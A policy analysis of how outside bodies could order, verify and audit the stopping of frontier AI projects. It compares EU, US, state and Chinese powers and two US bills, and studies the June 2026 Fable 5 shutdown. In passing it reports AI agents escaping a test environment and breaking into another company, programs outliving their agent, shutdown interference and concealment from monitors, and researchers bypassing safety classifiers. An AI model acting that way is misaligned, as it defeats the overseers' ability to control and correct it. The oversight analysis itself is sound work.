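# Outside oversight of a stopped AI project: who may order the stop, check it and audit it

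## What has to be stopped, checked and decided

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and they have mostly decided for themselves when a project was too dangerous to continue. In June 2026 a government forced Anthropic's released model Claude Fable 5 offline, and in July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Laboratories then began to announce pauses of their own.

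A stop is a temporary or permanent end to a stated set of activities, and a pause is a stop that the developer intends to lift. A stop applies to a flagged project, which is one that someone with standing has identified as too dangerous to continue as it is. The project may be a training run, a finished model or a whole line of research. The overseer is the outside party that checks the stop or examines the project, and it might be a regulator, a public institute, a private auditor, a nonprofit, a court's monitor or a foreign inspector.

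### From chips to customers

A frontier project uses many thousands of chips, in data centres that are usually used for other work as well. The processing that the chips do is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. During a training run, the chips pass a huge body of text and other data through a model and gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Runs last weeks or months and hardware fails, so engineers save checkpoints, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as snapshots of a model partway through training.

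Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or finding a flaw in one, a scoring system grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An RL run therefore combines training with inference, which means running a trained model, and the model often has a computer and software tools to use. Developers also run inference for their own staff, who use unreleased models to write code and do research before the models are released to customers.

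A good deal can go wrong before a model is released. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI notes in its October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, long before release. A stop that only blocks the release would leave those risks in place.

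The steps needed to stop a project depend on its stage. An engineer can halt a training run by ending a job on a cluster, which loses any progress since the last checkpoint. An RL run is harder to stop. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that a program launched by an AI agent may keep running after the agent has stopped, so the shutdown needs an independent check before any restart. To end internal inference, the developer has to cut off its own researchers and every automated process that calls the model. The withdrawal of a released product is the easiest stop to observe, because customers notice within minutes, but if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

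The stages can also be stopped and restarted separately. When OpenAI lifted its September pause, it announced the return of "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An order could have allowed one of these activities and kept the other paused. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, starts from a draft international agreement under which developers would give up frontier research but could still serve their existing models to customers. Busy chips would then not indicate a breach, so the overseer would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this task workload classification.

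Weights remain after any of these stops because they are files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A developer that has idled every chip it owns can load the last checkpoint and continue from there at any time. Deleting the weights would destroy evidence that an investigator needs, and an outsider still could not be sure that no copy survived.

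### Ordering, verifying and auditing

Public debate about oversight tends to treat three separate powers as one. Ordering a stop means giving a binding instruction, which requires the authority of a government body or a court. Verifying a stop means establishing, from evidence the developer does not control, that a stated activity has ended. Auditing means examining the developer's systems, records and practices against its own claims or an outside standard.

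Brundage and colleagues define verification more broadly, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and they treat it as one part of an audit. After a stop order, there is good reason to keep verification and auditing separate, because checking whether a run has ended is narrow and urgent work. Finding out why the model behaved as it did is broader and less urgent, and requires training data, records and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's first engagement inside OpenAI, on a question of that sort, will take six people four months.

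A judge who orders a developer to halt an RL run can punish disobedience but cannot see whether the chips have stopped. The firm that rents out the data centre can see that they are idle, but it has no authority over the developer and no right to read its files. A nonprofit with a contract to read those files may conclude that the run was dangerous, but it can only tell people, and only if the contract allows it.

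Actual arrangements are similar. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to search its largest RL run to date for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the developer intended. The terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample its checkpoints, but give it no power to halt the run. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would deliberately divide the powers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, an under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers, while the commerce secretary could suspend development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In WLRN's account, neither the assessors nor the secretary is expressly responsible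 for confirming that a suspended company has stopped.

### Contract, statute, court order, treaty

Oversight is sanctioned when someone entitled to authorise it has done so. The developer can consent by contract, a legislature can pass a statute, a judge can issue an order, or states can agree on a treaty. Which of these the overseer relies on matters mainly when the developer stops cooperating.

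Most existing oversight depends on the developer's consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Even government bodies have relied on consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's systems. A contract binds the developer to its terms until it expires. The overseer can complain of a breach, and perhaps sue, but it cannot make the developer renew the contract or widen its scope.

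A public pledge gives less than that. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. In thezvi's judgement, the agreements the company signed with four assessors on 16 November fell well short of this, because the assessors get no access to the company's internal chat and none of them is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which staff they may talk to. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says that assessors will see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, and that this is a first phase. Whatever the access is worth, outsiders had no means of enforcing the original promise.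 Nor can they enforce the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A statute does not depend on the developer's consent. A company that defied a suspension under the Frontier Act would face civil or criminal penalties, and its only respectable alternative to complying would be to challenge the order in court. The weakness of a statute is that officials have only the powers the legislature wrote into it. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill of July 2026, would require developers to maintain the means of shutting their systems down. This would help whoever orders a stop, but it would not show that anyone had obeyed. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act falls between contract and statute. It specifies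 when developers need an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*), but companies choose whether to sign it.

A court order binds the company named in it, and a company that ignores one risks punishment for contempt, but such an order is hard to get. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and asked a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The suit does not oblige OpenAI to stop anything until a judge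 rules, either at an urgent hearing or after a full trial.

Treaties bind states, so if a developer backs out, its own government has to compel it to comply, and that requires domestic law. If the government itself backs out, the other parties have only the usual diplomatic remedies. The strongest model on paper is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any facility in any member state at short notice, without the state being able to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection.

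### From the flag to the restart

Whatever its legal basis, the work falls into eight tasks.

1. **Flag.** Someone identifies the project as too dangerous to continue as it is.
2. **Order.** A body with authority tells the developer to stop, unless the developer has already decided to.
3. **Define.** Whoever drafts the stop lists the activities that must end and those that may go on.
4. **Appoint.** Someone chooses the overseer and settles who pays it.
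5. **Gain access.** The overseer gets into the systems and buildings, and talks to staff.
6. **Check.** The overseer establishes whether the listed activities have ended.
7. **Investigate.** It works out what the project did, and why.
8. **Decide on restart.** Someone with authority allows further work, allows it with conditions, or refuses.

In an emergency, several of these tasks will happen on the same afternoon, and the order should itself define what must stop. But early mistakes are hard to repair. If the order forbids "training" and doesn't mention internal inference, the overseer won't be able to tell whether a busy cluster is a violation, however much access it has at the fifth task. Checking also has to start before the investigation, because a project that is still running can do more harm and overwrite its own records.

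How much weight a flag deserves depends partly on who raises it, and the developer knows most. Large AI companies have published what Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will take certain precautions or hold back. Karnofsky conceded that these were often vague and preliminary, but defended them as first attempts that companies would improve with use. They may improve, but a company that writes its own threshold can also move it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed a tighter trigger, under which no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case (an organised argument, with evidence, that the activity is safe enough to go ahead). Under such a rule, a missing document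 would itself be a flag.

An outside evaluator sees less than the developer and has no product to ship. A common difficulty is that it isn't allowed to disclose what it saw. For example, Transluce, a nonprofit and one of OpenAI's four assessors, will be unable to publicly share results about internal-only models.

Employees can bypass such terms at some risk to themselves. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to uncover secret AI projects and suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report about the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration; thezvi takes no view on whether the dismissals were justified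 but sees a possible chilling effect on others.

A competitor might notice a rival's hiring, its chip purchases or a sudden jump in what its products can do. But it also gains if the rival has to stop, so its claims need independent support. A regulator or attorney general can act on a flag directly, but usually relies on what the developer has chosen to reveal. Bonta, for example, alleges in his complaint that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency.

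### Proving that nothing is happening

A developer can announce that it has stopped whether or not it has, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified the fixes. None of this suggests that OpenAI was lying, but outsiders had little to go on except the company's account.

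It is hard to prove that no forbidden run took place, because the overseer has to account for every place where one could have, while a single log file can show that one did. A developer might also disguise the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a company could split a large training run into many small ones to avoid detection.

Research is even harder to rule out, because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites an investigation by Barnett into the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That is one ten-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this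 small. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to push the frontier will eventually need an amount of compute that is easier to detect. This becomes less reassuring as AI systems take over more of the research, since they are far easier to copy and hide than human experts.

What an overseer can confirm depends on what it was asked to check. It has a fair chance of confirming that a large run at a known data centre has ended, but a poor chance of confirming that nobody is testing the same idea on eight chips elsewhere. Deception by the developer makes both harder to confirm. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

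## Who can order a stop: laws in force and proposed

In the European Union, the United States and China, officials' existing powers mostly cover models that a company supplies to other people. Officials have little power over a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house. A judge can go further, but only after somebody has sued. Two bills before the US Congress would give officials emergency powers, and one, the Frontier Act, would also cover training and internal use.

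### The European Union

The AI Act puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

A case may begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model qualifies for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. An alert does not itself order a stop, but it lets the Commission start investigating, using its powers over documents and models in Articles 91 and 92. The Commission can also act without an alert.

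Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal keeps the model from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers customers who already have it. A developer that refuses the request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

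Before the Commission acts, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. Article 94 applies the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, so the Commission must state its exact grounds and give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it may act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure, which stays in force meanwhile unless the judges suspend it.

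None of this applies to the training of a new model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to models on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 makes a similar exception. Internal use is less clear-cut. Recital 97, which is explanatory and not binding, exempts a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect individuals' rights. An unreleased model that writes software for a company's customers might not qualify for this exemption.

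The Commission could also try to rely on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Once a model is on the market, the Commission might argue that this duty covers further RL on it and request a pause to reduce the risk. It would first need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", and the developer could make a credible counterargument based on Article 2(8).

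### US federal powers and promises

Export control is the closest thing to a federal stop power in force. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this on a single company by letter, effective immediately. In June 2026 it issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

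The department needs only a judgement about national security or foreign policy to act. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The company has few grounds for appeal, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which businesses usually use to challenge a federal decision as arbitrary. The company can still argue that the department violated the constitution or exceeded its powers.

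Export control is an awkward way to stop dangerous work because it applies to the movement of technology, not its creation. A US company that trains a model on American chips with American staff exports nothing. The department could hinder a laboratory with many foreign researchers by requiring a licence for each of them, but it could not use this authority to order the laboratory to end a training run.

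The US government's other arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to take part in tests of their models' cyber capabilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Even if the government learns something alarming in those 30 days, the company can still release the model. The White House Accord of 29 September doesn't give anyone the power to order a stop either.

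The Super Intelligence Force, a federal body with a 120-day charter, seems unlikely to order a stop because its chairman has rejected a pause. A body that a president creates also has no authority over private companies beyond what Congress has already granted to the president or the departments. To get a stop, the Force would have to persuade the Commerce Department to use export controls, or persuade the company itself.

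### State laws

The states have acted faster than Congress, but they have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A developer's published framework therefore has to address dangers inside the laboratory, but no state official can order the work to end if the framework addresses them badly.

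New York came closer to creating a power to order a stop. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the act into line with California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to submit safety frameworks and incident reports to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

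The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to the Frontier Act from one of its two main sponsors, lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as state frontier-safety statutes. It lists transparency, outside audits and incident reporting as the subjects these laws cover, but not stop orders.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private outside bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.

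### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can cover a released model, internal use or a training run, because its scope depends on the wrong the plaintiff proves rather than on a list of powers in a statute. The plaintiff needs a recognised legal ground, but that ground can be much older than AI, as in California's pending suit against OpenAI.

A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency it can do so without hearing the other side, though such an order normally lapses after 14 days. A preliminary injunction lasts until the trial. To get one, the plaintiff has to meet the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) by showing that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of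 hardships favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. State courts apply similar tests.

Anyone seeking an injunction to stop an AI project will find irreparable harm difficult to show. In *Winter* the court required the harm to be likely, not merely possible. If a plaintiff proves that a training run has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster, most people would want the run stopped, but the disaster is still unlikely. A judge might treat exposure to the risk as the harm, but no plaintiff could count on that. Injunctions therefore suit cases where a model has already done damage and may do it again.

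A judge can impose fines that grow daily for contempt and can jail the people responsible. A company may appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. In California state courts, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, such as install a monitoring system, but not an order to refrain from something, such as continuing a run.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, allow regulators to suspend a service. Under Article 21, regulators use existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to punish violations where those laws apply. Where they don't, regulators may issue a warning or order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they may order it to suspend the service. The provider can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue, but the order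 normally stays in force in the meantime.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so internal use and training runs are not covered. The trigger for a stop order is a breach of the rules, which cover unlawful content and personal data among other things, rather than a finding that a model is dangerous. Chinese officials can also press a company informally to stop, but outsiders can't rely on that pressure or check it.

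### The Frontier Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would fill much of the gap by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use of a frontier model" on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

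The order could cover a whole project or one part of it. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped evade it. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to any version the developer made by changing the weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on the stopped model's outputs. Without that clause, a developer could copy the weights, run a few hours of further training and claim to have a different model.

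The bill leaves open whether it covers a model's first training run before the run passes 10^26 operations, though a sentence in the final text could settle this. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than that amount, so a developer could argue that a first run has not produced a frontier model until it passes the threshold. However, the secretary's power expressly covers development, and the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. An RL run on a large finished model clearly qualifies, because the count includes the compute spent on the original.

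In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, effective as soon as the developer receives it. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too pressing. After the order, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that came sooner. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could expect the order to end by about day 38, unless the secretary had issued a final order by then.

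A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that date. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and could then go to the court of appeals. No court could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might spend 45 days under an order before a judge considered whether the facts supported it.

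Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. Anyone who wilfully broke an order would risk ten years in prison, which may deter an executive more than the fine would. The attorney general could also obtain an injunction to enforce the order without showing irreparable harm, so the problem with *Winter* would not arise.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

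The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require companies to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. If DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, including any of those steps. The company would have to preserve the system's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

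DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry (data the systems send automatically), an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Section 8 of the Frontier Act has no such requirement, which is its main omission.

The four kinds of covered incident are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Some of these require no victims, so in that respect the threshold is lower than the Frontier Act's. But the incident must already have happened, and outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

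That exception might have excluded the incident that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. DHS could reasonably argue that the exception doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents left that environment when they broke into another company's servers. But the text favours OpenAI on whether the bill covers an unreleased model.

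The bill might also fail to cover new products, because it applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate technology, none could qualify in its first year on the market, when its dangers are least familiar. DHS could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Models with published weights are a harder problem, and Lieu, the bill's sponsor, has said that the bill as written would not affect them.

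A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the federal court of appeals in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the Frontier Act's figure, but the bill contains no prison terms.

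### Too late or too sweeping

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, welcomed the Frontier Act but objected that the government would get its strongest tools too late. It wants officials to be able to push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that developers would have to report even a harmless loss of control, but officials could act only on large events. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment and did $10 million of damage, the developer would have to report it, but officials would probably not issue an order.

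The bill's definitions partly answer Fathom's objection. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the disaster could be years away. But a court might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning, and a cautious secretary might wait for more evidence in case it did. The objection is stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act, under which nobody can order anything until an incident has occurred.

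The literal reading eases the worry that a stop would come too late, but it adds to the worry that one would be ordered too readily. If any present and material risk is enough, a politically appointed secretary could shut down a company's main product on a preliminary view of the evidence and keep it shut down for six weeks before a judge looked at the merits. The secretary could do this to a company that had annoyed the president and leave its rivals alone. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own safety tests, so a company that looked hard for dangers would be supplying the case against itself, and some companies might respond by looking less hard.

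Industry groups have so far published criticism only of other provisions. NetChoice, a trade association, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft threatened trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Matt Schruers, who heads another association, the CCIA, warned in March that overly restrictive rules "may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He was talking about a White House plan for national AI legislation, but a stop order would be an obvious target for such a challenge. However, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

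The fear of overreach is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the law already in force. A developer that receives an export-control letter has no right to a hearing within 30 days, no fixed expiry date and little prospect of a court review on the merits. The Frontier Act would provide all three. It would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an export control that rested substantially on that ground. Officials would no doubt justify the next export control on ordinary national security grounds, and a court would have to decide whether to accept that explanation.

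Both powers are discretionary, a weakness that gets less attention. Under the Frontier Act, a licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. The current secretary serves a president who, WLRN reports, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

### Prospects in December 2026

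Congress has passed neither bill. The Frontier Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the act's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But on 19 November Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original would have blocked new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. She has not released the text, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

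The AI Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't become law by then, it expires and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Its chances may be better next year, since Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be in the House leadership, but the president can veto it.

Congress could also order a stop itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would introduce a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they defined to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Under a ban, no official would have to find a particular project dangerous, but someone would still have to decide which projects the definition covered, and that could be just as contentious.

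### The powers compared

| Holder | Trigger | Reach | Speed | Maximum penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act (in force) | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Models on the EU market; not the training of a new model | Ten working days' notice, or none if urgent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU General Court, within two months |
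| US Commerce Department, export controls (in force) | National security or foreign policy | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals; not training as such | Immediate, by letter | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Very limited |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier-safety laws | No known stop power | Disclosure, incident reports and, in some cases, audits | – | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $3 million for repeat violations | Ordinary courts |
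| US courts, injunctions (in force) | A lawsuit and, before trial, probable irreparable harm | Any activity connected to the proven wrong, including training | Hours for a temporary order; weeks or more otherwise | Contempt: escalating fines, jail | Higher court, usually at once |
| Chinese regulators, 2023 measures (in force) | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Services to the mainland public | No fixed period | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Reconsideration or lawsuit |
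| US commerce secretary, Frontier Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use and release | Immediate; 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| US Department of Homeland Security, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident outside testing | Large commercial systems offered to others | As soon as practicable | $20 million a day | Petition within 48 hours; court of appeals within 60 days |

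## A stop imposed from outside: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline by sending the company a letter about exports, and it lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's warning. They probably overestimated the danger, judging by the evidence made public since.

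### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for everyone. It came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among those who tested these safeguards before the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. In another Axios report, an Anthropic source claimed that officials had explicitly approved it.

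On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not elaborate. Gizmodo links the 90-minute deadline to the written order, but Anthropic said in its statement that the order arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the deadline in Axios's timeline. It didn't mention a deadline, so the 90-minute figure rests on anonymous sources. Users lost access to Fable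 5 by about 10 pm.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main requirement. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models anywhere or to transfer them to any "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

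### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

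Both apply to exports, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as one. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the department, that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation. A rival distills a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules already let companies share compiled software with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

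Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, so the legal argument depends on how serious Amazon's bypass was.

### Two accounts of the evidence

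Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the exercise on weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration.

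Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says Amazon bypassed the classifiers only for requests within that margin. The company also argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to narrow bypasses, so recalling models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

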